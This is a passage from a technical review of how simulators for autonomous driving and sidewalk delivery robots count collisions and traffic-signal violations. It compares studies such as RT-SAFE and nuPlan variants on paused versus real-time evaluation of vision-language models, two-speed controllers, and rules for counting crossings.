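Jaeger and colleagues ran the cleanest test of how much the traffic matters. They made a simulated car follow the path that a human driver had taken in each of 1,118 short nuPlan scenarios, first among replayed traffic and then among IDM traffic. The car completed 99.0% of the route both times, but its collision score fell from 98.8 to 85.6 out of 100. Only the vehicles' behaviour had changed, and an at-fault collision with a vehicle reduces a scenario's score to zero, so the switch added at-fault collisions in roughly 13% of scenarios. A car on a fixed path can't respond to danger, so the result doesn't measure human skill, but it does show that the fault rule can count collisions against a car because of what the traffic model did. The collision scores of the five driving programs that could respond changed much less, by −2.8 to +1.0 points.

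In *When Planners Meet Reality*, Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) replaced the IDM vehicles with SMART, a model that learned from recorded traffic how vehicles move and respond to each other. They ran 13 driving programs and the recorded human path through 1,090 scenarios with each kind of traffic. Overall scores, which combine safety, progress and comfort, fell by 2 to 8 points for 12 of the programs and stayed the same for the other. The human path scored 94 with replayed traffic, 80 with IDM and 76 with SMART.

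Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that IDM traffic makes driving programs look better than they are. The overall scores support this, but the evidence on collisions is more mixed. The collision score got worse for eight programs and better for five, with changes from −4.4 to +3.9 points. Progress fell for 11 of the 13, so much of the overall drop came from cars that didn't get as far. The effect was larger in dense traffic. The best program's overall score fell from 66 to 29 in ten crowded lane-change scenarios, though with so few scenarios each one can move the average by up to ten points.

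*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also put learned traffic into nuPlan and got nearly the opposite result. Both papers used a set of especially hard scenarios, and their overall scores are directly comparable.

| Tested driver | IDM, Hagedorn and colleagues | SMART, Hagedorn and colleagues | IDM, Peng and colleagues | Learned traffic, Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | 69 | 64 | 68.8 | 85.9 |
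| PDM-Closed, hand-written rules | 76 | 74 | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PlanTF, imitates human drivers | 59 | 58 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion Planner, imitates human drivers | 68 | 63 | 68.8 | 75.7 |

The two studies' IDM columns agree to within about a point, so the groups were running nearly the same test. With learned traffic, however, PDM-Closed beats both imitators in one study and loses to both in the other. One likely reason is that Peng and colleagues' model controls only the vehicles that interact most with the tested car, while the rest replay the recording. Their traffic therefore probably stays closer to what the human driver encountered, which would favour the human driver's path and programs that imitate it.

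Peng and colleagues also report collision rates for a single program, Diffusion Planner, in eight-second simulations. Its collision rate was 1.53% with replayed traffic, 2.33% with IDM and 1.45% with their own learned traffic. With another learned model, which didn't update its vehicles' plans frame by frame, the rate was 8.92%. The choice of traffic therefore changed the program's collision rate sixfold.

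Learned traffic can also bias a test. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, trace some of its bad behaviour to gaps in the recordings. A driver may brake for an obstacle that the recording car's sensors couldn't detect, and a model trained on that recording can learn to brake for no reason. A tested car that ran into the back of such a vehicle would be at fault under NAVSIM's rule. Wang and colleagues cut collisions in the simulated traffic by 31.2% by adding a second model that scores possible moves using the whole scene.

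Testers can check how the simulated traffic behaves before they rely on a collision count. *ReactSim-Bench* has 2,636 scenarios in which the tested car departs from its recorded behaviour, and it measures whether the surrounding vehicles respond safely. A sidewalk version with pedestrians would be more useful here. The pedestrians in SimWorld-Robotics turn gradually towards their goals, and Zhuang and colleagues describe no rule that makes them steer around the robot, so some of GPT-4o's dynamic collisions were probably pedestrians walking into the robot it controlled.

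### Whether to count every collision

The argument for counting only at-fault collisions is that a test should measure the robot, not the simulated crowd. If simulated pedestrians can't detect the robot, counting every collision penalizes it for standing on a busy sidewalk, and a developer might train it to dodge people who would walk around it in reality. Counting only at-fault collisions removes some of this noise, which matters most when comparing two robots or finding out what to fix.

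The argument for counting every collision is that a pedestrian is hurt just as much whoever caused it. *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (2022) describes a trial in which a real robot briefly touched a participant's foot. An outside observer would hardly have noticed, but the participant's ratings were clearly negative. Tests of robots among people usually ignore fault. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) recommends a plain count of collisions, and *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) reports the share of episodes in which the robot collides with a human.

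Counting every collision is better for a claim about pedestrian safety. A fault rule can discard real harm, such as when a robot stops suddenly in someone's path, and the human-path test shows that the rule doesn't reliably remove false collisions either. Giving simulated pedestrians some ability to avoid the robot is a better way to deal with their inability to see it. However, *Responsibility and Engagement* cites studies in which people around real robots did much of the avoiding. Simulated pedestrians who dodge as well as real ones would hide a clumsy robot's mistakes, so a test that uses them should also record how often they had to get out of the way.

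## Collisions that happen while the agent is deciding

Simulated pedestrians can walk into a robot only while the simulator's clock is running. Many simulators, like UrbanGround, stop the clock while the model chooses an action, so pedestrians don't move even if the choice takes 40 seconds. On a real sidewalk, a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 56 metres in that time.

While the robot is deciding, someone may bump into it, or the street may change so that the action it chooses is no longer suitable. In RT-SAFE, Xu and colleagues count passive and active collisions separately. A collision is passive if the contact occurs while the agent is deciding, and active if it occurs while the agent is carrying out an action or recovering from an earlier contact.

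*DPed-VLN* (2026) compares indoor trips in which pedestrians never move with trips in which they walk around. NaVILA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements, had a human collision rate of 2.11% with frozen pedestrians and 40.17% with moving ones. Its success rate hardly changed (23.02% against 21.61%), so a test that reported only success would have missed the increase in collisions. The frozen pedestrians stay still while the robot moves as well as while it decides, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking time.

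One way to isolate it is to charge the model for the time it takes. Zheng et al. (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, let the simulator catch up after each decision by

$$F_{\text{inf}} = \lceil t_{\text{inf}} \times \text{FPS} \rceil$$

frames, where $t_{\text{inf}}$ is the model's thinking time in seconds, FPS is the number of frames per simulated second, and the brackets mean rounding up. At 30 frames per second, a decision that takes 18.9 seconds costs 567 frames, during which the agent stands still and everything else moves. RT-SAFE gets the same effect more directly by leaving the engine running while it waits for the model's answer.

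### How RT-SAFE runs a trip

RT-SAFE has 36 delivery routes on five city maps. Each route is a series of waypoints along sidewalks and crosswalks, among pedestrians, rolling balls, other robots and traffic. The easy, medium and hard settings use the same routes with 60%, 80% and 100% of these moving actors.

At each decision, the model receives a picture from the robot's viewpoint, marked with seven numbered places the robot could move to. It also receives frames from the previous action and a text description of the robot's position, next waypoint and recent collisions. It then picks one of 16 actions: seven moves of 1, 2 or 4 metres, six turns, and three waits of 1 to 3 seconds. The robot moves at 2 m/s, so the longest move normally takes 2 seconds. The robot stands still while the model decides, and no separate program can move it out of someone's way.

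Xu and colleagues tested eight vision-language models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Vision-Exp, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6. Each model ran every hard route twice from the same starting scene, once with the world paused while the model made decisions and once in real time. This gave 288 matched pairs of trips.

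### Paused and real-time results

The success rate was 91.3% in the paused world and 94.1% in real time. Safe success, which in RT-SAFE also requires avoiding traffic violations and contact with hazards such as puddles, fell from 19.8% (57 trips) to 0.7% (two trips). Collisions rose from 3.31 to 40.68 per trip, and 34.31 of these were passive.

The table gives each model's results in the hard setting. The thinking times and decision counts are from the real-time runs. The last column shows passive collisions divided by total thinking time, which is roughly the seconds per decision multiplied by the number of decisions.

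| Model | Seconds per decision | Decisions per trip | Collisions, paused | Collisions, real time | Passive collisions | Passive collisions per minute of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.8 | 56.3 | 3.28 | 18.94 | 13.56 | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.2 | 55.0 | 4.53 | 20.89 | 12.03 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.7 | 55.6 | 2.53 | 29.81 | 21.78 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.6 | 69.8 | 2.83 | 33.03 | 27.50 | 1.9 |
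| Inkling | 31.2 | 43.5 | 1.22 | 36.64 | 34.25 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.2 | 72.9 | 5.42 | 36.78 | 29.25 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.8 | 57.3 | 4.00 | 71.03 | 63.47 | 1.6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 38.2 | 67.5 | 2.69 | 78.36 | 72.61 | 1.7 |

The paused ranking did not predict the real-time one. Grok had the third-fewest collisions in the paused world and the most in real time, while Sonnet went from second-worst to second-best. The rank correlation between the two is about −0.05, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

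Most collisions are passive because the robot rarely moves. Averaged over the eight models, it spent about 19 minutes of each trip deciding and about one minute acting. But even if every active collision added a 6-second recovery, active collisions were about twice as frequent per minute of acting as passive collisions were per minute of deciding.

Active collisions also rose, from 3.31 to 6.38 per trip. Part of the increase is because the robot made more decisions in real time (59.7 per trip against 46.4), but active collisions per decision still rose by half. Xu and colleagues attribute the rise to actions that no longer suit the scene by the time they begin. Another possible cause is that a pedestrian who bumped into the robot during the decision was still pressed against it when it started to move.

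Collisions with vehicles, the most serious kind, end the trip and account for every failure in both modes. They fell from 25 in the paused world to 17 in real time, a difference small enough to be chance. This decrease explains why success could rise while total collisions grew twelvefold. The extra collisions were overwhelmingly with people, and the robot could continue after them.

### Slow answers and extra reasoning

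Xu and colleagues then tested how closely collisions follow thinking time, using each model's averages over all three settings. Mean response time alone explains 78.4% of the variation across models in collisions. Response time multiplied by the number of decisions, which approximates the total time spent thinking on a trip, explains 93.4%.

The number of decisions matters. Inkling took 26.0 seconds per decision on average, about four times as long as Astra, but had nearly the same number of collisions (21.9 against 22.4). It favoured long moves, so it needed only 38.5 decisions per trip, compared with Astra's 51.7.

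Eight points are very few for a regression, though, and the result depends mostly on two of them. DeepSeek and Grok were by far the slowest models per trip and averaged more than twice as many collisions as the other six. Without them, response time explains only about 1% of the variation and total thinking time about 22%. So the regression mainly shows that two very slow models collided a lot. It can't show whether they collided because they were slow or because of something else they had in common.

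The reasoning-effort test is better evidence because it compares each model with itself. Most providers let users choose how much a model reasons before it answers, and Xu and colleagues ran the hard routes in real time at three of these effort levels per model. Between the default and the highest level, the average response time roughly doubled, from 19 to 39 seconds, and collisions rose from 40.7 to 62.0 per trip. Passive collisions rose from 34.3 to 56.1, while active ones fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9. The success rate barely changed (94.1% to 94.8%).

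Sonnet is the clearest case of a model that made better moves but had more collisions overall because it took longer to decide. At its highest effort level, its active collisions fell from 8.9 to 1.8 per trip, but its response time rose from 5.2 to 24.2 seconds and its passive collisions from 12.0 to 44.7. Extra reasoning also didn't reliably improve the moves. Astra's active collisions more than doubled, from 8.0 to 17.0, and Gemini's and Inkling's also rose.

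Answering faster did not always reduce collisions. At low effort, Fable took only 2.8 seconds per decision, but 59% of its choices were turns or waits. It needed 113.6 decisions per trip and had 25.3 collisions, compared with 18.9 at its default effort level. Five of the eight models had their fewest collisions at the lowest effort level, three at the middle level, and none at the highest.

### How much of the increase comes from the test itself

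The two modes differed in their prompts as well as their clocks. The real-time prompt included a warning that long moves increase the model's exposure to moving obstacles, while the paused prompt included an assurance that thinking time carries no risk. Moves of 4 metres made up 32.7% of choices in paused mode and 15.2% in real time. Shorter moves mean more decisions, and each decision adds thinking time, so the warning may have caused passive collisions.

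The extra decisions can't account for most of the increase, however. If collisions are proportional to the number of decisions, the real-time runs would still have about 32 collisions at 46.4 decisions per trip, nearly ten times as many as the paused runs.

A bigger problem is that passive collisions are hard to interpret. Because RT-SAFE counts repeated contacts, the 34.31 passive collisions could involve far fewer people. The pedestrians also follow scripts, and neither Xu and colleagues nor Zhuang and colleagues describe a rule that makes them walk around the robot. A robot that follows a fixed path and stops for set periods, without consulting any model, would be a useful control. If it also had about two passive collisions per minute, the passive count would mostly measure how long a robot stands among pedestrians who don't avoid it. nuPlan's exemption for stopped vehicles wouldn't solve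 this, because it would remove nearly all passive collisions, even those that happen while a robot blocks a narrow pavement for 40 seconds.

Response times also depend on the provider's servers and software, so a model could score better because of faster hosting, without making better decisions. RT-SAFE avoids this in a separate training experiment by giving every method the same 3-second delay. Its main comparison doesn't equalize delays, so those scores depend on both the model and the service that ran it.

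The scores are also noisy. When Xu and colleagues ran eight of the hard routes with three random arrangements of actors, DeepSeek averaged 55.1 collisions with a standard deviation of 19.3. Fable's lead of two collisions over Sonnet therefore means little, but the difference of 50 between the fastest and slowest models is unlikely to be due to chance.

Computer games, which have no sidewalk crowd or repeated contacts, provide an independent check on the change in ranking. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on six types of game, including Snake and Tetris, with the game either paused or running during each decision. When the games were paused, GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds to respond, beat Jev, a much faster model, in five of the six. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. Speed alone wasn't enough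 to score well, since none of the 13 models tested averaged more than 16.62.

RT-SAFE's robot always stops to decide, so the test also leaves out the danger of moving during a slow decision. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), four general-purpose models drove a real Toyota Corolla around a 127-metre course of cones in a parking lot, with a safety driver's foot over the brake. The car followed each command until it expired or the model replaced it. With GPT-6 Astra, the car typically travelled about 4 metres between taking the last image the model saw and accepting a new command. Claude Fable 5.1 took a median of 22.2 seconds to issue a command, and the previous one always expired first, so the car kept stopping. Only Astra finished the course. Delay was only part of the problem, because misread cone lines ended most of the other attempts.

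### Controllers that run at two speeds

A deployed robot would normally be able to react while a large model is still computing. In a two-speed design, the slow model interprets the scene or the instruction every few seconds, and a fast controller steers many times a second using current sensor data. The controller can brake or swerve without waiting for the slow model. *LISN* (2025) reports an average of 7.1 seconds for its slow model and about 5 milliseconds for its controller. RT-SAFE's passive count measures models without a fast controller, so it is a poor forecast for robots that have one.

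*TIC-VLA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a controller that acts ten times a second while a slower model updates its guidance about every two seconds. The controller also receives the age of the guidance and the distance the robot has moved since the model began working on it. In 85 simulated tasks in a warehouse, a hospital, an office and an outdoor sidewalk scene, the robot hit a person or an object in 28.24% of episodes. When the controls had to wait for the slow model, it did so in 41.18%, or 11 more episodes. Some of that difference may come from training, because a two-speed version without the final round of reinforcement learning collided in 34.12%.

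A more telling result is that the collision rate stayed roughly level when Huang and colleagues lengthened the slow model's delay, as expected if the fast controller prevents the collisions. They also tested the system on a real four-legged robot, and it succeeded in 75% to 85% of trials depending on the computer, but each figure covers only 20 trials.

*Token-Wise Latent Streaming from Slow Reasoners to Fast Planners* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares one-speed and two-speed systems indoors, with the simulator either pausing while the model decides or continuing to run. The paper's own system, SPARK-VLN, passes the slow model's partial results to the fast planner while the slow model is still working. DualVLN, an earlier two-speed system, waits until the slow model has finished. The table shows results for five of the seven systems, in percent.

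| System | Design | Human collision rate, paused | Human collision rate, running | Success, paused | Success, running |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | One speed | 17.3 | 29.4 | 17.6 | 15.5 |
| NaVid | One speed | 11.8 | 32.1 | 36.4 | 25.4 |
| NaVILA | One speed | 25.4 | 39.3 | 37.2 | 29.0 |
| DualVLN | Two speeds | 42.0 | 46.6 | 26.2 | 22.9 |
| SPARK-VLN | Two speeds | 24.8 | 29.3 | 41.6 | 34.8 |

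Every system collided more when the simulator kept running while the agent decided. The collision rate rose by less than 5 points for the two-speed systems and by 12 to 20 points for the one-speed ones, so separating the two loops seems to make a robot less sensitive to delay. But the separation doesn't make a robot safe if its fast loop is bad at avoiding people. DualVLN, a two-speed system, had the highest collision rate of all seven systems, whether or not the simulator paused.

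Streaming partial results, SPARK-VLN's main innovation, raised success from 24.8% to 34.8% compared with waiting for the complete answer, but it barely changed the collision rate, which went from 29.7% to 29.3%. Hu and colleagues also tested the fast planner without the slow model by giving it the goal's coordinates. Its collision rate still rose from 5.9% to 17.5% when the simulator stopped pausing, so the slow model isn't the only cause of the extra collisions.

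Other work measures how close a robot comes to danger. *AsyncShield* (Yang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a remote model's delayed directions to account for the robot's movement during the delay, then lets a small controller with a laser scanner depart from them to avoid obstacles. Over 600 simulated episodes with an unreliable network, the robot spent 1.3% of its time dangerously close to an obstacle, compared with 5.5% when it followed the delayed directions unchanged. With a steady delay of only 0.2 seconds, the figures were almost the same, at 1.2% and 5.2%. The improvement therefore came mostly from local obstacle avoidance, and much less from coping with long delays.

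The most relevant field test took place on real sidewalks. Peng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Brain, Fast Planner*, used a four-wheeled delivery robot whose fast planner proposes new paths five times a second. A vision-language model looks at a picture with the best candidates drawn on it and chooses one, but its answer arrives 1.5 to 3 seconds later. Instead of following that outdated path, the robot favours current paths that resemble it. It chooses the path $\tau_i$ with the highest value of

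$$p(\tau_i) = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{planner}}(\tau_i) + \alpha\,p_{\text{VLM}}(\tau_i), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+1}\,e^{-\Delta t/\tau_{\text{decay}}} .$$

$p_{\text{planner}}$ is the planner's preference, $p_{\text{VLM}}$ is higher for paths closer to the model's choice, and $\lambda$ sets the model's influence. That influence fades with the age of the advice, $\Delta t$. With a decay time $\tau_{\text{decay}}$ of 4 seconds, advice that is 3 seconds old has 47% of its original weight.

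A human operator took over 0.87 times per 100 metres with the combined method, 3.49 times when the planner worked alone, and 8.15 times when the robot followed the model's outdated choices. Following the slow model literally was therefore worse per metre than not consulting it, partly because the robot that did so covered only about half as much ground per minute as the planner alone. Per minute, the rates were similar, at 1.19 takeovers for the robot following outdated choices and 0.99 for the planner alone, while the combined method needed 0.24. Peng and colleagues counted takeovers for leaving the sidewalk and other unsafe situations as well as for imminent contact, so the test doesn't show how many collisions the combined method would prevent.

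## When crossing a street counts as a signal violation

Counting signal violations requires a rule about where the robot may be while a signal is against it, because no physical event marks a violation the way contact between two shapes marks a collision. The same crossing can break one reasonable rule and satisfy another.

### One crossing under several rules

Under an entry rule, the robot commits a violation if it enters the crossing while the signal forbids it. Under an occupancy rule, the robot commits a violation if it is on the crossing at any time while the signal forbids it, even if it entered legally. A stop-line rule works like an entry rule but uses a line painted before the crossing as the boundary. A program can also check occupancy at regular intervals and count the checks that find the robot on the crossing while the signal forbids it.

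Suppose a robot moving at 1 m/s enters a 15-metre crossing on WALK, the American pedestrian signal that permits crossing, and the signal changes after 12 seconds. The robot still has 3 metres to go, so it spends 3 seconds crossing against the signal. An entry rule gives 0 violations, an occupancy rule gives 1, and a check every second gives about 3.

To write this out, let $x_t$ be 1 if the robot is on the crossing at check $t$ and 0 if it isn't, and let $r_t$ be 1 if the signal forbids crossing at that moment. For a single crossing,

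$$\text{entry}=\sum_t r_t\,x_t\,(1-x_{t-1}),\qquad \text{occupancy}=\max_t r_t\,x_t,\qquad \text{checks}=\sum_t r_t\,x_t .$$

The table applies the rules to this crossing and to four variations, with "red" standing for any signal that forbids crossing.

| What the robot does | Stop-line rule | Entry rule | Occupancy rule | Check every second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters on WALK, signal changes after 12 s | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
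| Same, but freezes for 30 s when the signal changes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 33 |
| Enters 1 s before WALK begins | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Crosses entirely on red | 1 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Rolls over the line on red and stops before the crossing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Checking every second makes the robot that froze look twice as bad as the one that ignored the red signal completely. The entry rule avoids that, but it gives the same score to a robot that entered one second early and a robot that crossed entirely on red. It also doesn't penalize poor planning. A robot that enters with one second of WALK left will spend 14 seconds on the crossing against the signal, but its count stays at 0.

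The simulated pedestrians and cars in SimWorld-Robotics avoid that last problem by starting across an intersection only if the light is green and will stay green for more than 15 seconds, according to Zhuang and colleagues. The robot in the example would just have had time to finish crossing under that rule. But the tested robot gets no countdown, so it can't apply the rule.

Authorities that fine drivers tend to use some form of entry rule. *What is running a red light?*, from Prince George's County, Maryland, excludes a motorist who is already in the intersection when the signal turns red, for example while waiting to turn left. *Violation Definition*, from the City of Miami Springs, Florida, sets the boundary at the stop line and requires the vehicle to continue through the intersection, so the robot in the table's last row would not be fined there. Britton's *Red Light*, a help page for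 a system that monitors fleet drivers, uses an occupancy rule, which also counts a vehicle that hasn't completely passed through the intersection when the light turns red.

The timing of the signal also affects the count. According to *Red light running*, a page by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, lengthening the yellow light by about a second in Philadelphia reduced red-light violations by 36% before any cameras were installed. A simulator's designer can similarly change the count by accident. If WALK lasted 15 seconds in the example instead of 12, the occupancy count would fall from 1 to 0 with no change in the robot.

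### Which signal a delivery robot must obey

A street corner may have separate signals for vehicles and pedestrians. WALK often ends while cars travelling in the same direction still have a green light, so a robot that starts crossing in that interval violates the pedestrian signal but not the vehicle signal.

According to Xu and colleagues, Washington State law generally restricts personal delivery devices, the state's term for these robots, to sidewalks and crosswalks and requires them to obey pedestrian crossing signals. The state's section on pedestrian control signals names both pedestrians and personal delivery devices in its title. A test meant to show that a robot could operate legally in Washington should therefore check whether the robot obeys the pedestrian signal and record any time it spends on the roadway outside a crosswalk. Other places may set different rules, and a larger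 machine that travels in the road would probably have to obey the vehicle lights.

RT-SAFE follows this law fairly closely. A robot commits a violation if it enters a crossing without a WALK signal or enters the roadway outside a marked crossing. Each crossing or excursion counts once, and a robot that entered on WALK may finish after the signal changes. The example robot would therefore have no violations. In 864 trips across the eight models and three difficulty settings, Xu and colleagues recorded about 170 entries against the signal and roughly one illegal entry elsewhere on the road. Entries outside crosswalks were probably rare because the test gives the robot waypoints that lie on sidewalks and crosswalks.

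SimWorld-Robotics is less clear. Zhuang and colleagues describe the same traffic-light check for simulated pedestrians and vehicles and don't mention a separate pedestrian signal. They also don't specify whether a violation requires the robot to enter the intersection on red or only to be in it on red.

### Rules for cars, and standing still at green

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* lists running a red light as an infraction separate from collisions, with a smaller penalty than any type of collision. In the sample log, running one light produces a single entry with the light's identification number and the car's coordinates. This suggests that the program records one event when a car runs a light and doesn't add up the time the car spends in the intersection. The criteria don't define exactly when a car has run a light, so they don't settle how to count a car that is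 halfway over the line when the light changes.

CARLA has separate rules for excessive caution. It ends a route if the car takes no action for 180 simulated seconds, and it penalizes a car that drives much more slowly than the vehicles around it. A driving program therefore can't get a good overall score by waiting at a green light, but the waiting doesn't appear in the red-light count.

Wang and colleagues, whose learned model of traffic came up earlier, use a single count for vehicles that run a red light and vehicles that stay stopped on the approach to an intersection while the signal for their direction is green. They include the second fault to catch simulated cars that block an intersection for no reason, which a count of red-light running would miss.

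They report the percentage of scenes with at least one violation. Most vehicles in a scene aren't facing a signal at any given time, so a percentage of all vehicles would look small even if nearly every vehicle that reached a signal violated it. They also argue that a single car running a red light can make the whole intersection's behaviour implausible.

By this measure, the recordings of real traffic had a violation in 20.7% of scenes, although each scene lasts only about nine seconds. Real drivers are unlikely to have run that many red lights. Goldenbeld and van Schagen's *Traffic rule violations* puts red-light running at a few drivers per 1,000 vehicles. At three per 1,000, even a scene in which 30 vehicles passed a signal would include a red-light runner less than 9% of the time. The green-light half of the rule probably explains many of the other violations. It has no exemption for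 a driver blocked by a car that hasn't moved yet, and the fifth car in a queue normally stands still for several seconds after the light turns green. Errors in the recorded signal states may also contribute.

The recorded rate of 20.7% is a more useful baseline for the simulated traffic than zero. CAT-K, an existing traffic model, had a rate of 36.5%, which fell to 26.6% after Wang and colleagues added their correction. The corrected rate is only about six percentage points higher than the recorded one.

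A sidewalk test could use a similar rule to detect a robot that never crosses. The rule would need to exempt a robot that correctly waits on WALK for a turning car to clear the crosswalk. It would also be better to report failures to cross separately from crossings against the signal, because the two faults need opposite corrections and a combined count doesn't show which one a robot has.

### The agent that froze on red

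In SimWorld-Robotics, Gemini 2.5 Flash had more than twice as many signal violations per trip as either of the other two models. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this to the agent often stopping "even when already within the intersection", not to a failure to stop at red lights.

If the program counted only entries into the intersection, a robot couldn't add to its count by standing still. So if freezing raised Gemini's total, the program must have counted at least some of the time the robot spent in the intersection on red. Because the test counts actions, each further action the robot took while stuck could have added one violation. Gemini's count was about five actions per trip higher than the other two models' counts, a difference that a single freeze could produce.

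Suppose a rule counts one violation for each action a robot spends on the road while the signal is red. A robot that ignores a red light and crosses 15 metres of road in three moves of 5 metres gets 3 violations. A robot that enters legally, then stands still for eight actions after the signal changes, gets 8. A rule that counts only entries on red would give the first robot 1 violation and the second 0. The two rules rank the robots in opposite orders, and only the entry rule singles out the robot that chose to cross against the signal.

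Still, the frozen agent's violations are more than a quirk of the scoring, because the middle of the intersection is about the worst place to stop. When the signal turns red for a robot in the road, it generally turns green for the traffic coming from the side. Gemini applied a correct and normally cautious rule (stop at red) in a situation where a person would know to keep walking. Zhuang and colleagues classify this as a weakness in pragmatic reasoning.

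Gemini also had the fewest collisions with moving objects, 4.29 per trip, but that doesn't mean freezing was safe. The figure counts pedestrians and vehicles together, so it doesn't show how often a car hit the stationary robot. The count may also be low because the robot was standing in the road instead of on the sidewalk, where it would have met more pedestrians.

A robot that freezes in the road can commit many signal violations, but the same fault causes none at that crossing if the robot freezes at the kerb. In RT-SAFE's training experiment, Xu and colleagues trained a small model to copy the choices of an expert program. At crossings with signals, the model gave waiting only a slightly higher probability than moving. When the robot always took the most probable action, it sometimes waited at the kerb forever, and it reached its goal in 34.4% of trips. When it instead chose at random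 according to these probabilities, it reached its goal in 87.5%.

Reporting two numbers would separate these cases better than reporting one. The first is how many times the robot entered the road against the signal, and the second is how many seconds it spent there against the signal, whether or not it entered legally. Gemini's freezing would raise only the second. The second is also more useful for training, because a frozen robot can limit a per-second penalty by leaving the road, while a penalty for entering stays the same however long the robot remains. A robot that never leaves the kerb would score zero on both, so the success rate has to be reported with them.

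### Violations without collisions, and collisions without violations

Signal violations and collisions are separate events. A robot can cross an empty street on red without hitting anything, or hit a pedestrian on a sidewalk where there is no signal.

On real streets, most violations by pedestrians harm no one. Goldenbeld and van Schagen report that the share of pedestrians and cyclists who cross on red can exceed 50% at particular places and times, which could not continue if a large fraction of them were hit. They also cite an estimate that a pedestrian's risk of a crash is eight times higher when crossing on red than on green or yellow. A violation is therefore a warning sign even though a crash rarely follows. The eightfold figure may be too low for a robot, because people who cross on red often look for a gap in the traffic first, and a robot that has misread the signal may not.

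Most collisions in the simulated tests have nothing to do with signals. In RT-SAFE's hard setting in real time, the robot averaged 0.18 traffic violations and about 41 collisions per trip. Compared with runs in which the simulation paused while the model was thinking, violations fell slightly, from 0.22 per trip, while collisions rose twelvefold. Counting only violations would therefore not have revealed the largest safety problem in the test.

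Slower models may violate more signals, since WALK can end while a model is still deciding to go, but the evidence for this is weak. Over all three difficulty settings, the two slowest models, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had the most entries against the signal, at 0.28 and 0.25 per trip. The other six had between 0.13 and 0.21. But Inkling, which was also slow, had 0.18, fewer than the much faster Claude Fable 5.1, at 0.21. With about 20 violations per model, these differences could easily be due to chance.

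### RT-SAFE's released vehicle

RT-SAFE deliberately links traffic violations to collisions. Whenever the robot commits a violation, the simulator places a vehicle 3 to 9 metres up an intersecting lane. When the robot enters the area where their paths cross, the vehicle starts moving along its lane at 4.5 m/s, or about 16 km/h. It covers the distance in 0.7 to 2 seconds, during which the robot can move 1.3 to 4 metres at its normal speed of 2 m/s. The program records the violation and any resulting collision as separate events, and the collision ends the trip.

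Xu and colleagues wanted violations to have a physical consequence. Without one, an agent could often cross on red and arrive unharmed, and a developer who looked only at arrivals would miss the violation. The released vehicle also lets a model trained in the simulator learn from the consequences of crossing on red as well as from a penalty.

However, this means the two counts are no longer independent. Across the eight models and three settings, 171 vehicles were released and 46 hit a robot, so about 27% of violations led to a crash. That percentage depends on the starting distance and speed chosen for the vehicles, as well as on how the robot moved. If the vehicles had started 30 metres away, many robots would have finished crossing before the vehicles reached them. The figure therefore can't be used to estimate how dangerous it is for a delivery robot to cross on red.

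The link also changes the meaning of RT-SAFE's vehicle collisions. In the 288 hard real-time trips, the robot had 17 collisions with vehicles, and released vehicles hit it 17 times. The two counts also match for each of the eight models, so ordinary traffic apparently never hit the robot. The simulator's ordinary cars obey the signals, so they have few ways to hit a robot that crosses on WALK. On a real street, a driver might run a red light or turn across the crosswalk without looking, and hit a robot that had obeyed every signal. RT-SAFE's low number of vehicle collisions is not evidence that a robot would cope with such drivers.

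Even the success rate depends mostly on signal violations. Across all three settings, 48 of the 864 trips failed, and the 46 hits by released vehicles account for nearly all of these failures. A model that never entered a crossing against the signal would have arrived almost every time, however many pedestrians it bumped into. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest success rate of the eight models, 90.7%, although it didn't break unusually many signals. Released vehicles hit it in 10 of 19 cases, compared with 3 of 20 for GPT-6 Astra. Some of that gap may reflect how the models moved once in the road, but with so few cases, much of it could be luck.

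Adding RT-SAFE's violations and vehicle collisions together would count one mistake twice whenever a released vehicle hits the robot. The log lists the events separately, so anyone reporting the results can avoid this by separating collisions with released vehicles from all others. Testers could also use a different design, with the same cross traffic whether or not the robot has broken a rule and a few drivers who break rules too. A robot that crossed on red would then be in danger only when a car was coming, and testers could measure how often a violation leads to a crash instead of largely setting that rate themselves.

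## Turning counts into rates and a single score

Ten collisions in 100 metres are far worse than ten in 10 kilometres, but the count is the same. To compare robots, testers divide the count by exposure, which is the distance travelled, the time taken or the number of encounters. Some tests then combine several kinds of event into one score. Either step can change which robot looks safer.

### Choosing what to divide by

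Most of the collision counts so far are averages per episode. These averages compare robots fairly if every robot completes the same trip, but a robot that fails early has little chance to hit anything. RT-SAFE's training experiment shows how much the choice of denominator matters.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small vision-language model. First, an expert program that could read the simulator's hidden data, such as pedestrians' velocities, made 105 training trips. From these recordings the model learned which actions lead to better results in the long run, a method called offline reinforcement learning. The trained model then made 120 trips, and they trained a fresh copy on both sets. They tested this copy and the untrained model twice on each of 16 routes from two new maps, with the crowd from the easy setting and a 3-second delay for every decision.

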